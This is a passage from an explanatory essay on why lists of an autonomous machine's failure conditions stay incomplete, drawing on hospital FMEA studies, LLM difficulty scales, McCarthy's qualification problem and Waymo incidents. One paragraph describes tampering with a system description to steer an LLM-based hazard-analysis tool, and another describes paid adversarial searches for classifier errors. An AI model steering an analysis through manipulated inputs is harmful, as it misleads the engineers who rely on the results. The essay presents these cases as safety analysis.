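Shebl's two teams scored failures so differently that no failure appeared in both teams' top five. The highest score was 168 in one team and 576 in the other. If the hospital had decided to address every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have addressed 3 failures from one list and 34 from the other.

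Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why the multiplication is itself doubtful. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Small changes also have uneven effects. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give a risk priority number of 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to the severity score, which comes first, raises the first number to 256 but the second only to 216.

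An autonomous machine can store far more failure situations than a hospital team can act on, so engineers have less reason to shorten its list. But someone has to build and test a way for the machine to detect each situation. A company with a limited budget will still have to choose which checks to build, and an unreliable ranking could lead it to choose the wrong ones.

### Comparing the list with real incidents

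Two teams can agree and still miss the same failure, so Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' findings with the trust's database of reported incidents. The database contained 52 reports from January 2006 to January 2009 that involved the two antibiotics, and 22 of these fell within the scope of the analysis.

The teams had listed the types of failure involved in 13 of the 22 incidents (59%). Of the other nine, two were prescriptions to give the drug by the wrong route and seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams had more experience to draw on than most designers of a new machine, because staff in their own trust had reported these incidents before the teams were recruited.

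One team listed "failure to administer drug at correct time" and gave it the joint highest score, but considered only late doses, not doses that were never given. A HAZOP team would probably have found the missed dose by applying the guide word "no" to "the nurse gives the dose". The STPA question about omitting a command also leads to it. This suggests that using a second method may take less effort than adding a second team to fill gaps, although the study did not test that.

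The 59% is imprecise because it comes from only 22 incidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%. Reported incidents are also a poor sample of everything that goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records. If staff report some kinds of error more readily than others, the true share on the list could be higher or lower.

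The invented list for the drone covered 75% of failures. If it covered only 59%, with the same number of needless refusals, it would miss 164 of the 400 failures, and the failure rate among accepted missions would be 1.8% instead of 1.1%. That is still less than half of the 4% rate without a list. An incomplete list is therefore worth having, as long as the supervisor doesn't assume that a mission is safe from failure because the list doesn't rule it out.

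All nine incidents missing from the hospital lists belonged to two types, so two extra entries would have covered them. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. They add that collecting objective data on every possible failure would be slow and expensive, and that FMEA would then lose much of its appeal as a simple tool.

### From hospital wards to machines

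Some of this should carry over to autonomous machines. FMEA has been widely used in the aerospace and automotive industries, and engineers who apply it draw on memory and professional background just as hospital staff do. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment also had trouble noticing omissions, although they were judging an engineered product they worked on every day. Widespread use is not evidence that a method finds most failures. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, point out that one might expect such a popular tool to have an established evidence base.

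The hospital numbers are less likely to apply to autonomous machines, because experts may miss fewer failures in a machine that is well understood. Many hospital failures come from people who are busy, tired or unsure of a procedure, and they can make many kinds of mistakes. A drone's hardware behaves more consistently, and engineers can test it on a bench or in a simulator. A manufacturer's safety engineers may also spend months on an analysis, whereas the hospital teams were staff with other jobs to do.

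The drone's logs are also better than a hospital's records. The drone can log the wind, the light, its position and the quality of every photograph, so the company can check its list against almost every failure on past missions. The logs cover only conditions in which the drone has flown, so they will contain no failures in snow if the company never sends it out in snow.

The machine's list is also harder to write because it must include the circumstances that lead to a failure. A hospital team can list "omitted dose" and recommend a safeguard without knowing why a particular nurse will forget. But a drone cannot warn of a "blurred photograph" before takeoff unless its list includes the conditions that lead to blurring, such as strong wind or salt on the lens.

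The closest equivalent in Shebl's study is the list of causes. The teams named 21 and 32 causes, with 10 in common. The fish-counting method estimates a total of about 67 causes, and the teams together found 43. But several of the shared causes were as general as "lack of knowledge" and "time constraints", so the agreement on specific causes was even weaker. In a more direct test for machines, two engineering teams would write limits for the same drone and then fly it in conditions that appear on one list, both or neither.

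### Can a language model fill the gaps?

If every additional team finds new failures, a language model might be a cheap way to add another team. It can also do the repetitive work. Applying seven guide words to each of the 29 smaller steps in the second hospital team's description would produce 203 questions, and most people would give the last questions less thought than the first.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built free software that uses language models to carry out parts of an STPA (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy and saved the engineers time.

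This is good evidence that a model can do work that experts would otherwise do, but weaker evidence about what experts miss, because the experts' own analyses are the standard of comparison. A model that perfectly reproduced the two hospital teams' lists would have agreed with the experts 100% of the time and still missed all seven omitted doses. If it had added "dose omitted", a strict comparison with their lists would have counted the most useful entry as a mistake.

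A better test would compare the model's list with incidents that were new to both the model and the experts. Engineers could also use the overlap between the model's list and the experts' list to estimate how many failures are missing from both, but that estimate may be too low. A language model learns from text that people have written, including published hazard analyses, so it may omit the same failures as the experts, which would make the overlap misleadingly large.

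A company that relies on such a tool also has to consider how the tool can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool based on language models. The controllers include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards identified include an unlogged request to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. If someone removed the salty lens from the description of the drone's operating conditions, the tool might produce a seemingly complete list without it, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that reviewers might not notice.

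### Paying people to find errors

The methods described so far work best when experts can describe what each part is for. They are harder to apply to a program that learned its behavior from examples. If the drone's wire detector learned from photographs, no component inside it handles "wires against snow", so an engineer checking the components one by one will miss that problem. An alternative is to let people try things until the program fails.

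In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this in *Beat the Machine* with two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. One looked for web pages with hate speech and the other for pages with adult content, so that advertisers could avoid them. The researchers were most interested in *unknown unknowns*, cases where a program is confident and wrong. Random checks rarely find these. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a classifier catches 95% of hateful pages, an inspector would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one that it missed.

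The researchers therefore recruited people online to look for pages that would fool the classifiers. They paid one cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error they found. The first version of the task did not work well because people had to wait for a human judge to tell them whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, people mostly submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

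For comparison, human inspectors checked pages drawn evenly from every level of the classifier's confidence, a standard method that finds more errors than a random sample. They found errors in 16% of pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier. Among the pages the paid searchers submitted, the error rates were more than 25% and 27%. In a quarter of the errors the searchers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

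Attenberg and colleagues also found that the searchers' discoveries seemed to form coherent areas that the classifiers had missed altogether. A single discovery can therefore lead to a list entry that covers many similar cases. For example, a pilot who finds in a simulator that the drone cannot see one particular wire against snow has probably found a problem with all thin wires against snow.

The study measured how often an attempt succeeded, not what share of all the errors people found. With a 27% success rate, they could have found nearly every weakness or only a few. The bonus design also strongly affected what people looked for, so a company that paid pilots for any simulated crash would probably get many crashes in high wind, a problem it already knew about.

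Language models are harder to search in this way because users can ask them almost anything. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the models of the time failed more often on tasks that people considered harder, but had no range of easy tasks in which they made no errors. Trusting these models only with easy tasks therefore could not replace a list of their failures. The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

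Models have improved greatly since then. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16,108 questions to 15 models. Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, answered 10% correctly, GPT-4o answered 71%, and o1, which reasons step by step before answering, reached 84%. Current models are much stronger than o1. But a supervisor can't tell from a higher average which questions a model will still get wrong.

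### Scales of difficulty instead of lists of failures

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to predict individual failures without listing them. Experts write 18 general scales for what a task demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to model what other people think. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written description and three examples for every level. The model's results then show how much of each demand it can handle.

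One illustration uses a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing the two gives the supervisor a warning and a reason for the expected failure. The experts had to think of the scale in advance, but not of that particular task.

Two of the scales measure what makes a task harder without requiring a new skill. *Atypicality* measures how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorized the answer to a common question. *Volume* measures how long the task would take a competent person. Ten simple additions require no more mathematics than one, but a model that must get all ten right has more chances to make a mistake.

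The researchers had GPT-4o rate thousands of questions on 18 scales because people would have taken too long. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. The researchers measured each model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. A supervisor who can accept only one failure in twenty would have to set the limit considerably lower than 4.3.

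The researchers trained a separate program for each model to predict its successes from the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They compared these programs with two other predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a language model trained for the task, and the other used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives each method's average score across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models. The score is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

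| What was new to the predictor | Demand scales | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks (collections of test questions) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar kinds of questions, the scales did no better than the trained language model, though they needed seconds of computing instead of hundreds of hours. The scales had a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar questions and 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

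In the drone example, suppose a supervisor needs a predictor to catch 300 of the 400 failures in 10,000 missions, and its ratings for good and bad missions follow bell curves of equal width. It would refuse about 2,200 of the 9,600 good missions if its score were 0.84, and about 3,700 if its score were 0.75. A predictor with a score of 0.75 is therefore useful for comparing tasks, but would reject many good ones if used to decide which to turn down. The experts' list in the original example refused only 600 good missions, but that number was invented, so it does not show that lists are better.

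Stronger models were sometimes harder to predict. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions from the scales scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, although o1 made far fewer errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. They propose extending the scales upward and adding harder questions. This has become more pressing as models have improved, because researchers cannot find a model's limit on a scale where it succeeds at nearly everything.

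*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of test questions that can stand in for a large one, which makes models cheaper to evaluate. A list of one machine's failures would be much harder to reuse this way, because it describes that machine rather than the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues tested only language models, and they acknowledge that their scales exclude robotics and only partly cover navigation. An engineer could still apply the idea to the drone with scales for wind, light, nearby obstacles and the complexity of the pylon. The company would need enough test flights at different levels of these scales to find out where the drone starts to fail, and the drone would have to fail on some of those flights, at least in a simulator.

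The experts could also leave out a scale, just as they can leave out an entry on a list. For example, none of these four scales covers salt on the lens. Adding a fifth would require defining six levels of dirt and repeating some of the test flights, whereas one line on the list and a test photograph before takeoff would be enough. The company may therefore want scales for conditions that vary by degree and a list for problems like the salt.

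## Why can the list not be finished when the task is open-ended?

More teams, better methods and language models would all make the drone's list longer, and for some tasks they could finish such a list. Cao and colleagues needed only 15 conditions for their maze robot because they had built the maze and could keep everything else out of it. An *open-ended task* is one whose possible situations nobody can state in advance. Most work outdoors or among people is open-ended. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition of autonomy that assumes such tasks, because it requires a system to be able to respond to situations that its designers neither programmed nor anticipated.

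Software that relies on a fixed set of factors has trouble with open-ended tasks. Automated schedulers, which assign jobs to groups of unmanned vehicles, calculate faster and more accurately than people. But Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, calls them "brittle" because they can consider only the factors that designers identified and judged critical. Cummings, who supervised Clare's thesis, co-wrote the 2015 proposal for hand-coded confidence.

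A list of limits can fall short because someone can always add another condition, because conditions combine, or because rare events keep occurring. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that nobody can state every condition an action needs in order to succeed. He called this the *qualification problem*. His example in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) is the rule that people who get into a boat on one shore and propel it to another will arrive there. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. A programmer can add those exceptions, but a critic may then demand another, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

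McCarthy points out in *Circumscription* (1980) that using a rowboat requires the oars and rowlocks to be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Adding more such conditions makes the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition.

He also describes someone trying to solve an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries get eaten. The solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When he is told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The wording of the puzzle doesn't exclude any of these possibilities.

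The same critic could object to any list for the inspection drone. If the experts covered wind, satellites, low sun and salt, he would ask about a stork nesting on the crossarm or a kite caught in the wires.

This argument shows that no list is logically complete, but not that the gaps matter. A ferry company can safely ignore the hawk. The drone's owner could accept any number of missing conditions if together they caused only one failure in a million missions. The company has to count failures to find out whether the rate is that low.

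### Assuming that nothing else is wrong

People cross rivers without checking for sea monsters, and McCarthy wanted programs to do the same. His solution was a form of *default reasoning*, in which a program assumes that things are normal until it has evidence that they are not. The program uses the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. It then assumes that the only obstacles are those it can deduce from the facts it has, a step McCarthy called *circumscription*.

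For the drone, let Listed(z) mean that condition z is on the experts' list, and Prevents(z) mean that z would make the mission fail. If the experts are right about everything they wrote down, then for every z:

Listed(z) → Prevents(z)

Circumscription adds the reverse:

Prevents(z) → Listed(z)

Together, the two statements make the listed region identical to the failure region. The drone therefore acts as if its list were perfect.

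A system that uses default reasoning can withdraw an assumption when it receives new information. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. Default reasoning lacks this property, so logicians call it *non-monotonic*. A drone that has concluded it can photograph a pylon will drop that conclusion when it detects that its lens is dirty.

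McCarthy demonstrates the method with a program that moves toy blocks. It has a list of three things that can prevent a move: one of the objects isn't a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block to be moved is too heavy. If it finds none of these, it concludes that the move will work. If someone has glued the block to the table, that conclusion will be wrong, and the error will show only when the program tries the move.

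Default reasoning therefore lets a machine act on an incomplete list without making the list more complete. McCarthy calls the results conjectures, which are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a river-crossing puzzle, he writes, people take it as settled that there is no bridge, but someone standing beside a real river should treat that as a hypothesis. In 1977 he wrote that the question of when such a conjecture is plausible was completely unstudied.

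This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because the drone will report normal confidence in any condition that nobody listed.

Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested giving each unlikely obstacle a probability instead. He replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they usually have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. That is a good objection to estimating the chance of each unnamed obstacle separately, but the company can still use a record of past failures to estimate the overall chance that one of them occurs.

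### Why conditions multiply

Even if the experts could name every condition, they would still have to work out which combinations make the drone fail. Suppose there are 20 conditions, such as wind, temperature and battery age, and each has five levels.

| What the engineers want to cover | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of every condition | 20 × 5 | 100 |
| Every pair of values | 190 pairs of conditions × 25 | 4,750 |
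| Every triple of values | 1,140 triples of conditions × 125 | 142,500 |
| Every complete situation | 5²⁰ | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

Simulating the complete set at one flight per second would take about three million years. A million computers could finish it in three years, but adding a twenty-first condition would increase that to fifteen.

Covering every pair is far easier. Each flight has one value for each of the 20 conditions, so it tests 190 pairs at once. Covering all 4,750 pairs takes at least 25 flights, and in practice a few dozen, because some flights repeat pairs that others have already tested. Covering every triple takes at least 125 flights, and in practice a few hundred.

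Testing every pair of conditions is enough if no failure needs more than two of them to cause it. In the earlier example, the drone could cope with cold or with a headwind but ran short of power with both. A set of flights that covers every pair must include one with severe cold and a strong headwind, so the engineers would see the problem. This works only if the five levels include the ones that cause the failure and the drone fails every time they occur together.

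Suppose the drone runs short of power only when severe cold, a strong headwind and an old battery occur together. The test flights may include severe cold with a strong headwind only once, and the battery on that flight could be any of five ages. The engineers then have a four in five chance of missing the failure. Testing every combination of three conditions would expose it, but would miss some failures that need four.

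Engineers can often tell which larger combinations matter by asking what the conditions have in common. Cold, headwind and battery age all affect how much energy is left, so it makes sense to test them together. Salt on the lens and a missing entry in the pylon library are unlikely to interact, so testing pairs is probably enough. The combinations that need the most attention involve something several parts of the operation share, such as a battery, a radio link or a person who answers questions.

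According to Lyons and colleagues, traditional software testing cannot cover every combination of failures, so testers typically test each component in isolation and leave the interactions to later tests of the whole system.

### How long a realistic list becomes

A list of twenty conditions would be short for a driverless car. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) draw on their experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects to list what developers need to consider. The table shows how many entries their list contains.

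| Part of the list | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | 8 | Icing, glare, blue stop signs, evacuation rules for hurricanes |
| Objects and events | 17 | Funeral processions, falling leaves, attempted carjackings |
| Maneuvers and modes of operation | 4 | Parking, refueling, a change of owner |
| Faults and limitations | 21 | Bald tires, half-filled tankers, out-of-date maps |

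Choosing one entry from each row already gives 11,424 combinations, and most entries cover many separate conditions. The entry for weather and surroundings covers 11 conditions, from surface temperature to vibration. The listed faults include salt spray and smashed insects on sensors, so a drone designer who had read the list would have known that salt could get on the lens.

Koopman and Fratrik call their list almost certainly incomplete. Its main purpose is to stop developers from overlooking problems that somebody already knows about, and they hope that companies will share such information. They also warn that a combination of factors can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each one. They leave how to manage these combinations to future work.

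They recommend that developers either make sure the vehicle can handle a combination or declare it outside the vehicle's intended use. Even unlikely combinations matter, because in a large fleet some vehicle will often meet one. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) told a California regulator that it provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in the state. At 20,000 trips a day, a combination that occurs once in a million trips would occur about every 50 days.

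### Estimating how much is still missing

If a few kinds of failure are common and a great many are rare, the rare ones can together make up a large share of all failures. Engineers call these the *long tail*. No one can list them before they occur, but there is a simple way to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of kinds of failure recorded exactly once and N is the total number of failures recorded. If a company has recorded 200 failures, and 90 kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 90/200, or 45%.

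This works because the next failure relates to the 200 on record in almost the same way that each of those relates to the other 199. Of the 200, 90 were each the only failure of their kind, so the next failure has about a 90 in 200 chance of being of a new kind.

The drone fails on 4% of its missions, so about 1.8% of missions would fail in a way that nobody has recorded. Even if the company listed every kind of failure seen so far, and the drone recognized and refused every such mission, it would still fail on nearly 2% of the missions it accepted. The company can therefore know that the missing conditions matter in this example, even if it can't name any of them.

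If only four of the 200 failures were one of a kind, the chance that the next failure would be of a new kind would be 2%, and the company could reasonably stop looking. The tail of rare failures may be short for a robot in a fenced-off part of a factory and very long for a car in a city, so its length should be checked for each machine and job.

The estimate depends on how people sort failures into kinds. If the company files everything under "blurred photograph" or "crash", almost no kind will appear only once and the list will look complete. The kinds should be as specific as the entries on the list, such as "salt on the lens". The estimate also does not measure how serious the next new failure will be.

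The estimate mainly assumes that the environment is stable, so that the next failure comes from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones. A software update or a move to another region would break that assumption. The failures should also be independent. If one ice storm caused 30 identical failures in an afternoon, they would add 30 to N and nothing to N₁, and the record would look more complete than it is.

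### Listing what works instead

The main reply to all three arguments is that experts can list the situations in which the machine works, instead of those in which it fails, and have it refuse everything else. With this *positive list*, a situation that nobody thought of leads to a refusal instead of a failure, at least in principle.

Companies that build driverless cars already write such lists. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to operate. It might limit the system to certain streets, speeds below 40 miles per hour and weather without snow. The manufacturer defines the ODD, as the industry safety consortium AVSC (2020) points out. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* treats defining the ODD as the first step toward establishing what a system can and cannot do, so that people don't misuse it.

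The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. According to the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2022), it builds on a definition from the US Department of Transportation. The American version lists road types, speeds, environmental conditions and "other domain constraints", and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. Koopman and Fratrik found that these "other" constraints can be extensive and hard to list without a lot of experience. The definition itself therefore leaves the same gap in the positive list as there is in the negative one.

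ISO 34503, an international standard, provides a common vocabulary for ODDs, grouped into scenery, environmental conditions and moving things such as traffic. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects that this vocabulary describes the *operational domain*, roughly the surroundings in which a vehicle operates, and that SAE's definition does not relate the ODD to those surroundings. The distinction matters because the machine has to refuse whatever is in its surroundings but not in its ODD, and an engineer who looks only at the ODD can't tell how often that will happen.

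Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The next table shows how these scenarios would ideally be handled in each type of list.

| Scenario | List of failures | List of what works |
|---|---|---|
| Known and not hazardous | Accept | Accept |
| Known and hazardous | Refuse | Refuse |
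| Unknown and hazardous | Accept (missed failure) | Refuse |
| Unknown and not hazardous | Accept | Refuse (needless refusal) |

Under the standard, developers should reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, partly by trying to identify the unknown ones. Rabe (2026) notes that the standard includes a process for identifying events that trigger hazards, but lacks explicit support for managing training data and other needs of machine learning.

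A positive list would make the drone safer but much less useful. Suppose the company allows flights only in daylight, in wind below 6 meters per second, with good satellite reception, and to pylon types the drone has photographed before. Of the 10,000 planned missions, 6,000 qualify and 20 of those fail. The failure rate among accepted missions is 0.3%, compared with 1.1% for the original list of failures. But the positive list rules out 3,620 missions the drone would have completed, compared with 600 for the original list. It prevents 80 more failures but blocks 3,020 more successful missions, or about 38 for each additional failure prevented. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might accept a positive list for flights over a school and reject one for flights over empty fields.

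The 20 remaining failures show that the table of scenarios is too optimistic. A drone with salt on its lens can satisfy every condition on the positive list, because the list does not mention the lens. The company would call the mission "known and not hazardous" when it was unknown and hazardous. A positive list excludes an unforeseen situation only if that situation also violates a condition the experts listed.

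### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. When a car is uncertain, it may ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

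Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that some lights failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and cars waiting for an answer stood still. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

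In the terms used here, each request was a temporary refusal, since the car would not cross until a person agreed. Such refusals cause little delay as long as someone answers quickly, but a modest increase in requests can turn a brief pause into a traffic jam. If the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, they can keep up with 19 a minute, but at 25 a minute the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait seven and a half minutes.

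A car that declines to cross an intersection is already in the road, unlike a drone that declines a mission and stays at its base. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage, but believes that many incidents went unreported because staff were busy.

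Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that such a stop should count against the system's classification. Under SAE J3016, a level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for that condition, and thinks a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A positive list needs such a standard because refusing everything not on the list is safe only if the machine has a safe way to refuse.

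Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The facts support this, since the cars could handle a dark signal and the staff could answer a request. The failure came from the combination of many dark signals, a large fleet and a limited number of people. The 2019 list by Koopman and Fratrik includes the availability of traffic lights, and it includes delays in human intervention and one operator supervising several vehicles under a separate heading. A developer could have checked off all of these entries and still missed their combined effect.

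The blackout was foreseeable. Waymo called it a novel challenge, but SFMTA replied that everyone knows widespread outages and earthquakes will happen. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, the city's dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

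Waymo responded partly by naming the missing condition. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that cars in that region no longer need to request confirmation before crossing at dark signals. This should reduce refusals and prevent a similar backlog. In return, Waymo has accepted a slightly higher risk of missed failures, because the change removes a check it had introduced out of caution, and no one will be there to correct a car that misjudges an intersection.

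The new entry helps only in blackouts. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

The cars had a different problem on freeways, where they kept driving when they should not have. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes videos from May in which Waymo's cars appeared to go out of control in freeway construction zones. One passenger reported that a car drove through cones. The company suspended freeway trips, updated its software to handle construction and emergency closures better, and prepared to return at the end of July. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports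 that California ordered the company off the freeways in November after its cars had more encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Taking freeways off the positive list prevents these failures, but it also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well. Waymo could instead allow freeways and exclude construction zones, which would keep most of those trips. Its cars would then have to recognize every construction zone before entering it, including one that a road crew set up ten minutes earlier. The exclusion also would not cover freeway hazards that nobody has thought to list.

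## What happens to the list when the machine or its surroundings change?

Even a complete list is correct only for a particular machine, place, set of tasks and standard of success. If any of these changes, some entries may become wrong, and the machine may fail in new ways that the list doesn't cover.

### Four kinds of change

The surroundings can change while the drone stays the same. A wind limit of 10 meters per second may be right for pylons in open farmland, but if someone builds wind turbines nearby, the air becomes more turbulent and the drone may fail at 8. A change can also make the job easier. If the company cuts back the trees along a line, the drone may be able to photograph pylons it could not approach before.

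The drone changes through wear, software updates and retraining. Wear is gradual, and it can undermine entries that don't mention the machine's condition. The wind limit, for instance, assumes healthy motors. Israelsen and colleagues write that competence in a particular situation depends heavily on assumptions that designers make before and during their work, and motor condition is the sort of assumption that people rarely write down. A software update can change the behavior of a whole fleet within days. Retraining is especially hard to review because its effects don't appear in the code. If engineers retrain the wire detector on new photographs, it may get better at detecting wires against cloud and worse at detecting them against snow.

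People also give machines new tasks. A company pleased with its drone might start sending it out after storms, when broken cables hang in unexpected places. The old entries on the list may all still be true, but they now cover a smaller share of what goes wrong. Frizell and Weir (2024) discuss this problem for highly autonomous warships in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. They note that what counts as a complete task is partly a matter of opinion, and that designers may have to draw a boundary that later shifts.

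Finally, the company can change its standard for photographs. The failure region grows if the company demands sharper photographs, and shrinks if it buys software that can find cracks in blurrier ones.

The company chooses when to update the software, assign new tasks or change the standard, so it can schedule a review of the list for the same day. But a bearing can wear or a neighbor can put up a wind turbine without the company knowing, so it also has to inspect the drone regularly and compare recent results with older ones.

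### One update, two kinds of error

In the running example, the drone would fail on 400 of 10,000 missions, and the experts' list covers 900 missions, including 300 of those failures. Suppose the company keeps the old list after a software update that makes the drone steadier. The update fixes 250 of the 300 listed failures but causes 60 failures in situations nobody listed.

| | Before the update | After the update, same list |
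|---|---|---|
| Failures if the drone flew every mission | 400 | 210 |
| Failures the list prevents | 300 (75%) | 50 (24%) |
| Missed failures | 100 | 160 |
| Needless refusals | 600 | 850 |
| Failure rate among accepted missions | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Needless refusals per failure prevented | 2 | 17 |

The update nearly halved the number of missions the drone would fail. But the supervisor sees only the missions the drone accepts, where failures rose from 100 to 160, and could easily conclude that the update made the drone worse.

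The 250 missions that would no longer fail are now also being refused needlessly. The list was originally worth using if a failure cost more than twice as much as a needless refusal, but now a failure has to cost more than 17 times as much. Without the list, the failure rate would be 2.1%, so the company is turning down 850 good missions to reduce it by about a third of a percentage point.

Engineers can fix the needless refusals by testing the drone in each listed condition and deleting the entries that no longer apply. If the list had six equally common conditions and the update eliminated the failures in five of them, deleting those five would leave 150 missions covered by the list, of which 50 would fail and 100 would succeed. But all 160 missed failures would remain. The engineers couldn't use the list to find the 60 new ones, so they would have to repeat much of the search that produced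 it.

Software engineers commonly rerun old tests after every change, which is called *regression testing*. This can reveal a new failure only if one of the old tests covers the situation where the failure occurs.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In 2025, a software update to Waymo's driverless taxis caused a failure of this kind. Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. That autumn, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta on September 22. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side, passing near students who were getting off.

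Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were already programmed to move out of the way of a "priority vehicle", such as a bus. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

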